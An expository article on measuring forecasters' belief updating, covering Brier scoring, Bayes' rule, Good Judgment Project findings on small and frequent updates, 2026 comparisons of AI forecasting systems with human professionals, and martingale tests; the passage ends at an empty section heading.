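# Measuring and training AI belief updating against the habits of skilled human forecasters

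## Forecasting tournaments, scoring and AI forecasters

Belief updating is the revision of a probability when new evidence arrives. Forecasting tournaments are a good place to observe it, because people put probabilities on future events, change them as often as they like, and receive a score once the outcomes are known. The most accurate people in the best-known tournament changed their forecasts often and in small steps. AI systems now enter similar contests, and by the end of 2026 the best of them forecast about as accurately as the best humans. Whether they also update well is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because a forecaster who makes a small change may have weighed weak evidence correctly or may have underreacted to strong evidence.

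### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A probability forecast is a number from 0% to 100% for a question that will have a definite answer by a definite date. One question in the tournament described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. A forecaster might have answered 40% in September, 55% in October and 90% in November. A series of forecasts from one forecaster on one question is a forecast stream. Changing the number is an update, and re-entering the same number is a confirmation.

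The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Mellers and colleagues used the older version, which adds the squared error for the event happening to the squared error for its not happening. On a yes-or-no question this doubles every score, so the same 90% forecast scores 0.02 or 1.62, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it uses.

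The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, their expected score on the 0-to-1 scale is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p.

Tournament questions stay open for weeks or months, so organisers score the forecast standing on each day and average over days. If a question is open for 100 days and resolves yes, a forecaster who stands at 60% for the first half and 90% for the second gets the average of 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who stays at 60% throughout gets 0.16. People also choose which questions to answer, and some questions are easier than others. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes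 the standard correction, which subtracts the average score of all forecasters on a question from each forecaster's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores.

A good Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 30% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 30% occur. Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is the ability to give different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. For example, if 30 of 100 questions end in a yes, a forecaster who answers 30% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and scores 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. A second forecaster answers 60% to 40 of the questions, 24 of which end in a yes, and 10% to the other 60, 6 of which end in a yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores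 0.15, and the 0.06 improvement comes entirely from discrimination.

### Bayes' rule and the size of a step

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 0.25. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

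where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Suppose that 30% of leaders who are about to fall lose a minor vote in parliament the month before, and that 20% of leaders who survive do so too. News of a lost vote then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a fall. That is weak evidence. The table shows where it should leave forecasters who start from different places, next to evidence with a ratio of 10.

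| Probability before | After a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | After a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 91% |
| 20% | 27% | 71% |
| 5% | 7% | 34% |

A lost vote with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise a forecast of 50% by ten points, one of 20% by about seven and one of 5% by about two. A likelihood ratio L changes a probability p by p(1 − p)(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1)). For weak evidence, where L is close to 1, the change is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Weak evidence therefore warrants small steps, and smaller ones the nearer the forecaster already is to certainty. A forecaster who added ten points for every such vote would be right at 50%, but at 5% would be treating evidence with a ratio of 1.5 as if its ratio were about 3.4.

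Small updates can add up to a large one. Five pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 7.6, which moves a forecaster from 50% to 88%. This holds only if each piece is new. A second newspaper story that repeats the first has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change the forecast. The right-hand column of the table shows that an update can also be too small. A forecaster who starts at 5% and sees evidence with a ratio of 10 should move to about 34%, so moving only to 7% is a large mistake.

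### The Good Judgment Project and the superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required them to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. It began its first year with 2,246 people.

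Mellers and colleagues report on the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the organisers encouraged everyone to keep updating their forecasts until a question closed. They also randomly assigned people to receive a training module of about 45 minutes or no training, and to work alone or in teams. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy, and both effects remained after the researchers controlled for how early people forecast and how many forecasts they made per question.

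After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people known as superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. If luck had produced their first-year scores, those scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. They did not, and the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. Their lead doesn't reflect individual talent alone, though, because being selected also gave them unusually good teammates.

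The selection rule stayed simple. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe it as rank at the end of a season of roughly nine months and over 100 questions, with the Brier score as the measure for people who stated probabilities and earnings as the measure for those who traded in prediction markets. So "superforecaster" describes a track record and not a method. The rule did not mention small steps or frequent ones, and if superforecasters turn out to share a style of updating, that is a finding and not a consequence of the definition. (A score averaged over days does favour people who move early in the right direction, however they do it.)

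### What an AI forecasting system is

An AI forecasting system consists of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and supporting software called a scaffold. The scaffold searches for recent news, gives the model the question and instructions for answering it, and often runs the model several times and combines the answers.

Each in-house bot at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, searches the internet, passes the results to a model with a prompt of about 30 lines, collects five forecasts and submits a combination of them. The prompt requires the model to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes before giving a probability. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The prompt has no place for an earlier forecast on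 the same question, so a bot that returned to a question a week later would make its new forecast without seeing the old one.

Competitive systems are more elaborate. One from Cassi AI generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to analyse their reasoning and produce the final forecast. *FutureEval*, Metaculus' overview of its bot tournaments, reports that prize winners used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for other entrants. Most winners also combined several forecasts and adjusted the result to improve its calibration. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a similar figure, placing general-purpose models about six months behind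 specialised systems.

### Accuracy at the end of 2026

Two organisations run the main comparisons with expert humans. The Forecasting Research Institute maintains ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Some are "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The others are "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often call for judgement about one-off events.

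In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system led, with a p-value of 0.41 in the test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally good, so values this high mean that the data show no reliable difference, though one may still exist. Cassi's system was also the first identified AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. However, forecasters see the market price on those questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no entrant had reliably beaten it.

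The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It has relied on statistical extrapolation since then, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the July announcement for this, among other things. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objection to the age of the baseline is sound, and the institute concedes it.

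Metaculus avoids the problem by recruiting a human team each season. It compares ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), chosen for their record on the platform, with the ten best bots. It chooses the bots using a separate set of questions, so that luck on the questions both teams answer cannot affect which bots are selected. When a question resolves yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability divided by the Pro team's. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

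| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically put about 18% less probability than the Pros on what happened. At −0.26, the shortfall is about a quarter of one per cent. For the spring season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. For the summer, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so the result was close to a draw. Humans kept more of an edge when people and bots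 competed individually, with Pros taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have also done well in open competition. In 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, but now thinks they are close.

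### Why accuracy on one date says little about updating

Almost all of this evidence concerns single forecasts. In the spring Metaculus tournament, bots had an hour and a half to forecast each question and were scored on the forecast standing when it closed. ForecastBench takes one forecast on each market question. Two forecasters who both say 80% on the scoring date receive the same score, even if one moved up from 50% as evidence came in, while the other swung from 20% to 95% on a rumour and then back to 80%, or first looked at the question that morning.

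Scoring the same people at several dates is of limited help in measuring how well they update. Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts from the first and last weeks of questions that were open for at least a month. In the second year, untrained people working alone improved from 0.46 to 0.26 on the 0-to-2 scale, and superforecasters from 0.25 to 0.07. The two groups improved by nearly the same amount, and the superforecasters were already as accurate in the first week as the others were in the last, so much of their advantage was in place before most of the news arrived. Anyone paying attention would have made some of the improvement seen in both groups, because a question about whether something will happen by December gets easier in late November.

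The human baseline on ForecastBench has the same limitation. Good Judgment says the superforecasters worked largely alone and "with minimal updating", although discussion and revision are central to how they normally work. An AI system that matches this baseline has matched superforecasters at forming an estimate from the information at hand, but it could still be much worse than they are at updating on the following week's news.

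## How the best human forecasters update

The Good Judgment Project kept every forecast its volunteers entered, including revisions. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used four years of these records to study which updating habits go with accuracy. Earlier research had suggested conflicting answers. The psychologist Ward Edwards argued in 1968 that people are conservative Bayesians, who update in the right direction but not far enough. If that were the main error, the best forecasters should make larger updates than everyone else. Other psychologists had found that people overreact to recent or vivid news, which suggests instead that the best forecasters should make smaller updates.

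The best forecasters made smaller updates, and more of them. But much of the advantage associated with small updates was already present in their first forecasts, so the result is easy to misread.

### Frequency, magnitude and confirmation

Researchers already knew that frequent updaters tended to be more accurate. In a 2015 analysis of the tournament's first two years, Mellers, Stone and others found that accuracy correlated with how often people updated and how long they deliberated (3.6 minutes on average), but not with how many questions they tried (quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Nobody had yet tested whether the size of the updates mattered.

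Atanasov and colleagues distinguish three habits and illustrate them with a forecaster asked whether Bashar al-Assad will lose the Syrian presidency before a set date in 2020. The forecaster starts at 25%, later re-enters 25%, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%.

- Update frequency is the number of different forecasts, counting the first and leaving out confirmations. Here it is 3.
- Update magnitude is the average absolute size of the changes. Here it is (20 + 36) / 2 = 28 points.
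- Confirmation propensity is the share of all forecasts that re-enter the previous number. Here it is one in four, or 25%.

The researchers computed each measure for each question, then averaged it across a forecaster's questions. If someone made one forecast on a question and never changed it, that question counts as a frequency of 1 and is excluded from the magnitude calculation. Leaving a forecast unchanged therefore doesn't count as making a small update, but updating too timidly still can.

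The main sample was 515 people who worked without seeing anyone else's forecasts and who had updated at least once on ten or more questions. The tournament had 481 questions, half of which stayed open for more than 81 days. The average participant answered 113 questions and updated on 43 of them, so on most questions they gave a single forecast. Participants averaged 2.0 forecasts per question, and their average update was 20 points. Confirmations of an earlier forecast made up 19% of entries. The most common changes were ten and five points.

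Measuring updating habits and accuracy on the same questions would have been circular. Someone who badly misjudges a question at the start has to make a large update later, so that question would link large updates with poor scores even if the forecaster was usually excellent. The researchers therefore split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured updating on one half and accuracy on the other, and then swapped the halves. They did this for 50 random splits, which gave 100 sets of results, and reported the set closest to the middle.

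All three habits were stable. The correlation between the two halves of a person's questions was 0.98 for frequency, 0.83 for confirmation and 0.79 for magnitude. It was 0.75 for the Brier score, so a sample of someone's questions is a slightly more reliable measure of their updating habits than of their accuracy. An organisation can also measure updating before any question has resolved, so the researchers propose using it to spot talent early.

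The habits were also fairly separate. People who updated more often took somewhat smaller steps (a correlation of −0.26), but each habit accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other. Confirmation had no relation to magnitude, so people who made smaller changes were no more likely to confirm their existing forecasts. Deciding whether to change a forecast and deciding how far to change it seem to be different decisions.

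### How well the habits predict accuracy

The researchers then predicted each person's standardised Brier score on one half of the questions from their habits on the other half. This score is measured in units of the spread of scores on a question. Each coefficient below shows the change in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a habit, except for training, where it compares people who received training with people who did not. Lower scores are better, so a negative coefficient is associated with greater accuracy.

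| Predictor | Updating habits and training | With test scores added | With past accuracy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | −0.079 | −0.060 | −0.037 |
| Update magnitude | +0.098 | +0.105 | +0.024 |
| Confirmation propensity | +0.028 | +0.010 (not significant) | +0.020 |
| Training | −0.063 | −0.099 | −0.015 (not significant) |
| Fluid intelligence | | −0.064 | |
| Brier score on the other half | | | +0.173 |
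| Variation explained | 28% | 38% | 57% |

(The running text of the paper prints the last magnitude coefficient as −0.024. That is a misprint, since the paper's table gives +0.024 and 97% of the random splits produced a positive value.)

The model predicts a Brier score of 0.36, on the 0-to-2 scale, for an untrained forecaster with average habits. If the same person's updates averaged 10 points instead of 20, the predicted score would be 0.33, and if they averaged 31 points, it would be 0.39. Frequency has about as large an effect, since going from 1.1 to 2.8 forecasts per question improves the predicted score from 0.39 to 0.33. Confirmation matters much less, with a predicted score of 0.35 for someone who almost never confirms and 0.37 for someone who does so 37% of the time.

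The middle column adds scores from tests that 382 of the participants had taken. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems in logic and mathematics, predicted accuracy, but update magnitude predicted it better than any of the tests did. In the last column, which includes each person's accuracy on the other half of the questions, the coefficient for magnitude fell by three quarters. The size of a forecaster's updates therefore adds only a little information when their track record is already known.

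Frequent confirmation is also only weakly associated with inaccuracy on its own. Its plain correlation with Brier score was only 0.04, although Atanasov writes in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* that people who often confirmed were "generally inaccurate forecasters". People who confirm a lot also tend to update a lot, because both require logging in, and frequent updating goes with accuracy. Confirmation is associated with worse accuracy only when the model controls for how often people update. Confirming is sometimes the right response, as when a forecaster reads the week's news and finds nothing with a likelihood ratio far from 1.

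### Four kinds of updater

To see where the accuracy came from, Atanasov and colleagues divided people at the median of each habit, which was 1.6 forecasts per question for frequency and 19 points for magnitude. They then broke down each group's Brier score on the questions not used for the sorting:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.583 for every group.

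| Group | Forecasters | Brier score (0 to 2) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent updates | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent updates | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent updates | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent updates | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

The gap between the best group and the worst is 0.140, of which discrimination accounts for 0.119 and calibration for 0.021. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates were more modest about what they knew, but their main advantage was in giving high probabilities to things that happened and low probabilities to things that did not.

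People who made small, infrequent updates scored 0.394, slightly worse than people who made large, frequent ones. They were well calibrated but not very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, roughly as one would expect from people who start with a sensible number and then pay little attention. Small updates on their own were therefore a weak sign of skill, and the group that did really well made small updates often.

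### First forecasts and last forecasts

Small updates are associated with accuracy early in a question, and frequent updates are associated with it later. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the coefficient was 0.121 for update magnitude and 0.007 for frequency, the latter indistinguishable from zero. For the last forecast, the magnitude coefficient fell to 0.044 and the frequency coefficient was −0.181. When they divided each question's lifetime into thirds, the magnitude coefficient showed a similar decline, from 0.101 in the first third to 0.091 in the second and −0.001 in the last. By the end of a question, people who made small updates had no detectable advantage over people who updated equally often but made large ones.

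This makes sense if small updates mainly result from starting in the right place. Suppose two people forecast a question that will end in a no. One goes from 15% to 10% to 5%, and the other from 60% to 30% to 5%. Both move in the right direction every time, but the first has an update magnitude of 5 points and the second has one of 27.5. The first also has the better score averaged over the life of the question. The second person's mistake was starting at 60%, and they may have updated correctly from there.

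Atanasov and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that good forecasters know roughly how far to trust their earlier forecasts. A small update shows confidence in the previous forecast, and among these people that confidence was usually justified. Superforecasters' record fits this, since their initial forecasts were 50% more accurate than those of regular forecasters, according to an estimate in Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. That figure comes second-hand from notes on the book in the blog Biopolitics and Bionews (2016), but the first-week scores that Mellers and colleagues published show a gap of similar size between superforecasters and untrained people working alone.

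Frequent updaters logged in more often, clicked on more news links and tried more questions, and they scored higher on political knowledge and open-mindedness. Their first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but they kept collecting information and using it. Small updaters clicked on no more news links than large updaters and logged in less often, but they scored higher on fluid intelligence. In Scientific American, Atanasov compares the frequent updater to Aesop's tortoise and the small-step updater to the hare, which is ahead early in the race.

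Small updates and frequent updates are signs of different strengths, and only the frequency of updates is clearly connected to what a forecaster does after the first forecast.

### Superforecasters and the 3.5-point figure

The main sample includes future superforecasters only in the seasons before they earned the title. Atanasov and colleagues separately analyzed 175 people after they had earned it. These superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, with an update magnitude of 11 points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample.

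Multiplying these averages gives only a rough estimate of how much each group moved in total, but the difference is large. Superforecasters made about four updates per question after the first forecast, at 11 points each, for a total of about 45 points. The main sample made about one, at 20 points. Superforecasters therefore moved more in total despite making smaller updates, which suggests that they were not simply reluctant to change their forecasts.

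Even among superforecasters, people who made smaller updates were more accurate, with a coefficient of 0.100, almost the same as in the main sample. The coefficient for update frequency shrank by a third to −0.053 and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample explains some of this, but there may also be diminishing returns. A second forecast on a question otherwise ignored for three months probably adds more than a sixth forecast on a question already checked every fortnight. The comparison with ordinary forecasters is also confounded, because superforecasters all received training and worked in teams, where links from teammates must have prompted some of their updates.

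Writers on forecasting often say that superforecasters change their probabilities by 3.5 points on average, which is much less than 11 points. The smaller figure appears to come from an example in *Superforecasting*, where it is one superforecaster's average change on a single question about Syrian refugees. It illustrates how fine-grained one careful person's updating can be. The 11-point figure is the better guide to superforecasters in general because it covers 175 people and all of the questions on which they updated.

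Different ways of counting updates can produce gaps of this size even when the forecasts are identical. If a forecaster makes twenty 3-point updates on one question and a single 30-point update on another, the average over all 21 updates is 4.3 points. Averaging within each question first and then across the two questions, as the 2020 study did, gives 16.5. Including confirmations as changes of zero would also lower the average, from 28 points to about 19 in the Assad example. An AI system's average has to be calculated the same way as the human figure it is compared with, or the system may look much more or less cautious than it is.

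Very small changes can be meaningful when a superforecaster makes them. AI Impacts reports that rounding superforecasters' probabilities, probably to the nearest ten points, made them less accurate. Rounding would not have reduced accuracy if the last few points had been noise.

### What happens when the updates are rescaled

If small updates go with accuracy, people might have done better by making theirs smaller. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by adjusting forecasts people had already made. They kept each person's first forecast on a question and multiplied every later change by the same factor, trying factors from 0.7 to 1.3 in steps of 0.1. They limited the adjusted forecasts to between 0% and 100%, then scored the last one in each series.

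The Assad forecaster went from 25% to 45% to 9%, so the changes were +20 and −36 percentage points. Multiplying the changes by 1.3 makes them +26 and −46.8, and the forecasts become 25%, 51% and 4.2%. Multiplying them by 0.7 instead makes them +14 and −25.2, and the forecasts become 25%, 39% and 13.8%.

Shrinking the updates reduced accuracy, raising Brier scores by up to 4%. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by about 0.3% on average, and would have helped people who made small updates more, by about 0.7%. Larger updates would have improved the final forecasts of 65% of forecasters, smaller updates would have improved those of 25%, and none of the adjustments tested would have helped the other 10%. The best adjustment for the median forecaster was a 10% increase in update size.

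These forecasters, including the small updaters, were if anything slightly too slow to update. Choosing the right forecasters made far more difference than rescaling their numbers. In this part of the study, small updaters had an average Brier score of 0.22, about a quarter lower than the large updaters' 0.29. That difference is some 80 times as large as the average gain from rescaling.

The test has a limitation that comes from the arithmetic. All the changes in a stream are multiplied by the same factor k, so they add up to k times the total movement. Unless the stream hits 0% or 100%, the last forecast becomes

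first forecast + k × (last forecast − first forecast).

For the Assad forecaster with k = 1.3, this is 25 + 1.3 × (9 − 25) = 4.2, as before. The steps in between cancel out, so someone who went straight from 25% to 9% would get the same result as someone who first went up to 45%, perhaps because they believed a false report. The simulation therefore tests whether people had moved far enough from their starting point by the end. It can't detect whether they overreacted along the way and then corrected themselves. A separate test of how volatile the forecast streams were did find too much movement on average.

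Even so, the result rules out the simplest reading of the study, that small updates themselves cause accuracy. Making everyone's updates smaller made their forecasts less accurate. Shrinking the updates pulls the final forecast back towards the first one, which the forecaster made with less information.

"Make small updates" is bad advice because it copies superforecasters' visible habit without the good first forecast that usually lies behind it. Someone who starts at 60% when the evidence supports 10%, and never moves more than five points at a time, needs ten updates to get there. Their updates would be as small as superforecasters', but their forecast would be wrong for most of the life of the question. Tetlock's own advice, as AI Impacts summarises it, is to make many small updates and an occasional big one when the situation calls for it. The size of each update should depend on the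 likelihood ratio of the evidence.

### What an hour of training changed

Correlations between habits and accuracy can't show what would happen if people changed their habits. The project's training experiment comes closer, because the organisers chose trainees at random.

The course took up to an hour. The version that Mellers and colleagues describe taught people to look for a reference class (a set of similar past cases) and to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels. It also covered extending trends over time and warned against overconfidence, looking only for confirming evidence, and ignoring base rates (how often events of a given kind happen). Later versions addressed how to update in response to new information, but the course never advised people to make small updates.

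Trained people made smaller updates, averaging 19 points compared with 22 for untrained people, which Atanasov and colleagues report as a reduction of 12% (p = 0.012). They also updated about 15% more often, though that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.075). Their accuracy was roughly 8% to 10% better than that of untrained people in each of the four seasons.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain in accuracy from training came from changes in each habit. This method multiplies training's effect on a habit by the habit's association with accuracy. Training lowered update magnitude by 0.22 standard deviations, and among people with the same training status, each standard deviation of magnitude was associated with a difference of 0.13 in the standardised Brier score. The product is about 0.029, which is 29% of training's total effect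 of 0.098 (95% confidence interval 9% to 55%). The equivalent share is 17% for frequency (interval −2% to 35%) and zero for confirmation. Because magnitude and frequency overlap and the researchers analysed them separately, their percentages can't simply be added together.

According to the paper, training made people update in smaller increments, "which in turn boosted accuracy". The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the organisers randomised the training but not the size of people's updates. The method gives the right answer only if nothing else affects both update size and accuracy, and something else very likely does. If the course taught people to start from base rates, their first forecasts would have improved, leading to both smaller updates and better scores. The 29% would then partly measure the value of better first forecasts. The paper's simulation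 favours this interpretation, since shrinking the updates without changing the first forecasts made people less accurate.

Restricting the sample to people who had updated on at least ten questions also makes the trained and untrained groups slightly less comparable than they were at random assignment. Training seems to encourage updating, so the sample leaves out some untrained people who would have qualified if they had been trained.

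Atanasov and colleagues consider three explanations for why a general course in probability might lead forecasters to update in smaller steps. The first is that base rates give people a stable starting point, so each news story counts for less. They point to FiveThirtyEight's two forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election. The version that included economic indicators as well as polls moved less from day to day. The second is that trained people read more deeply and pick up many weak signals where others notice only the headlines. The data do not support this, since small updaters did not read more news. The third is that people learned to average conflicting sources. Someone who sees one poll with their candidate ahead and another with the same candidate behind will change their forecast less if they average the two than if they believe the latest one.

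Some evidence suggests that using base rates helps forecasters. The project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and AI Impacts reports that only the tag for comparison classes, another name for reference classes, correlated positively and significantly with accuracy. But it adds that questions with an obvious reference class may just be easier.

In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said the training course improved accuracy by about 10%, but he did not think it was the main driver of performance in the long run. He compared forecasting to riding a bicycle, which people learn by getting on one, not from a tutorial on Newtonian mechanics.

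### Effort, slow questions and a contrary result

The study's participants were volunteers who decided how much work to do. They received gift certificates worth $150 or $250 for answering at least 25 questions, and no money for being accurate. Under those conditions, update frequency is partly a measure of who stayed engaged. It would probably be a weaker sign of skill in a workplace where everyone has to review their forecasts every Monday, and weaker still for an AI system that runs on a timer.

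The questions also mattered, because most concerned political and economic situations that develop gradually. On a typical day, news about such situations has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so small steps are the right response. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to sport, where one event can decide a match, or to clinical trials, where the evidence arrives in a few large pieces. They doubt that slow-moving events explain the whole finding, because the tournament also covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

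Their breakdown by type of question is less reassuring. Among questions with a clear status quo, 77% ended with no change. The researchers divided all the questions into two groups. The first, 73% of the total, contained questions that asked whether something would happen by a certain date and ended in a no. The second contained all the others. The coefficient for update magnitude was 0.087 in the first group and 0.028 in the second, about a third as large and not statistically significant. The coefficient for frequency was similar in both groups (−0.053 and −0.045) and significant in both. Only 165 people had answered enough questions in the second group, so the estimate is imprecise and doesn't show that small steps stop mattering when the world changes. But the researchers believe their results would hold with more such questions, and these figures don't justify so strong a view, at least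 for magnitude.

A test made up mostly of questions on which nothing happens gives good scores both to skilled forecasters and to people who rarely update. On a question about whether a leader will fall by December, if the leader survives, the ideal forecast usually starts fairly low and drifts down as the weeks pass. A skilled forecaster does this, and someone who says 10% and hardly looks at the question again comes close. If the leader instead falls in November after a month of defections, the skilled forecaster should have raised the estimate a long way by then, while the other will still be near 10%.

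In a well-known study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found the opposite pattern at companies where experts adjusted statistical models' forecasts of product demand. As Atanasov and colleagues recount it, small adjustments made the forecasts worse and large ones made them better. Atanasov and colleagues suggest two reasons why their own results differed. Their forecasters were revising their own estimates and knew how much to trust them, while the business experts were revising a model's. The business experts may also have made small changes to look attentive, whereas tournament forecasters competed only on accuracy.

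Both explanations are plausible, and neither has been tested directly here. The two findings are compatible if what matters is the reason for a change. An expert who makes a large change to a model's forecast probably has information that the model doesn't include, such as a planned promotion, while one who changes it by 2% may just be tinkering. A superforecaster who moves by two points has usually read something that justifies a change of that size. A small update can therefore be either a well-judged response to weak evidence or tinkering, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

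The tournament data also can't show whether any single update was right, because nobody knows the correct probability of Assad's fall before or after a given piece of news. The researchers could only compare hundreds of people over hundreds of questions and see which habits went with better scores. In a laboratory task with coloured balls drawn from urns, by contrast, an experimenter can calculate the correct probability after every draw and check each update against it.

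## What counts as a correct update

Nobody can calculate the correct probability that a government will fall. However, forecasts that follow Bayes' rule have certain statistical properties regardless of the question or evidence, and researchers can test for these using only the forecasts and the outcomes. The tests can show that a forecaster updates too much or too little on average, but not whether a particular update was right, and a forecaster who ignores the news can pass them.

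### The martingale property

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's next forecast should on average equal the present one. This is the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives an event H the probability P(H), and will learn tomorrow whether E is true. Tomorrow's forecast will be P(H | E), the probability of H given E, with probability P(E). It will be P(H | not E) with probability P(not E). Its expected value is

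P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

Bayes' rule gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), so P(H | E) × P(E) equals P(E | H) × P(H). Likewise, P(H | not E) × P(not E) equals P(not E | H) × P(H). Since P(E | H) and P(not E | H) add up to 1, the two products add up to P(H).

In the earlier example, 30% of leaders who fall lose a minor vote in parliament, as do 20% of those who survive. A forecaster who puts the chance of a fall at 20% should expect a lost vote with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 22%. A lost vote should raise the forecast to 27.3%, and a won vote should lower it to 17.9%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 20%, the original forecast. Because a won vote is also evidence, a forecaster who raises the forecast after every lost vote but leaves it unchanged after every won one will drift upwards without justification.

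The property allows rises and falls to have different probabilities. In this example, a fall is more than three times as likely as a rise, but the rise is more than three times as large. A rational forecaster can't expect their forecast to rise or fall on average, so someone at 60% whose expected forecast for next week is 70% should be at 70% now.

### Predicting updates from earlier forecasts

If anything the forecaster already knew predicts their next update, they have made a systematic error. The simplest predictor to try is the forecast itself. The test takes many pairs of successive forecasts and fits a line:

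update = a + b × (forecast before the update).

For a Bayesian, a and b are both zero apart from sampling error. Suppose a forecaster's updates from 80% average −6 points and those from 20% average +6 points. The slope b is −0.2, so forecasts tend to move a fifth of the way back to 50%, and the forecaster would have done better to say 74% instead of 80%. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, as they would if the forecaster consistently underreacted to evidence. The Martingale Score, which researchers use to test language models, is based on this regression.

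Possible causes of a negative slope include overreaction to news and random variation in the forecasts, because a forecast that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. The outcome can also be treated as a final forecast of 0% or 100%. If someone makes only one forecast per question, the regression then tests calibration, meaning whether outcomes differ systematically from the forecasts.

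Augenblick and Rabin (2019) point out in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that any other function of past forecasts could serve as the predictor. The previous update is a common choice and works well for detecting people who overreact to a story and correct themselves the next day. Augenblick and Rabin developed a different test, based on how far a forecast moves in total.

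### Movement and uncertainty

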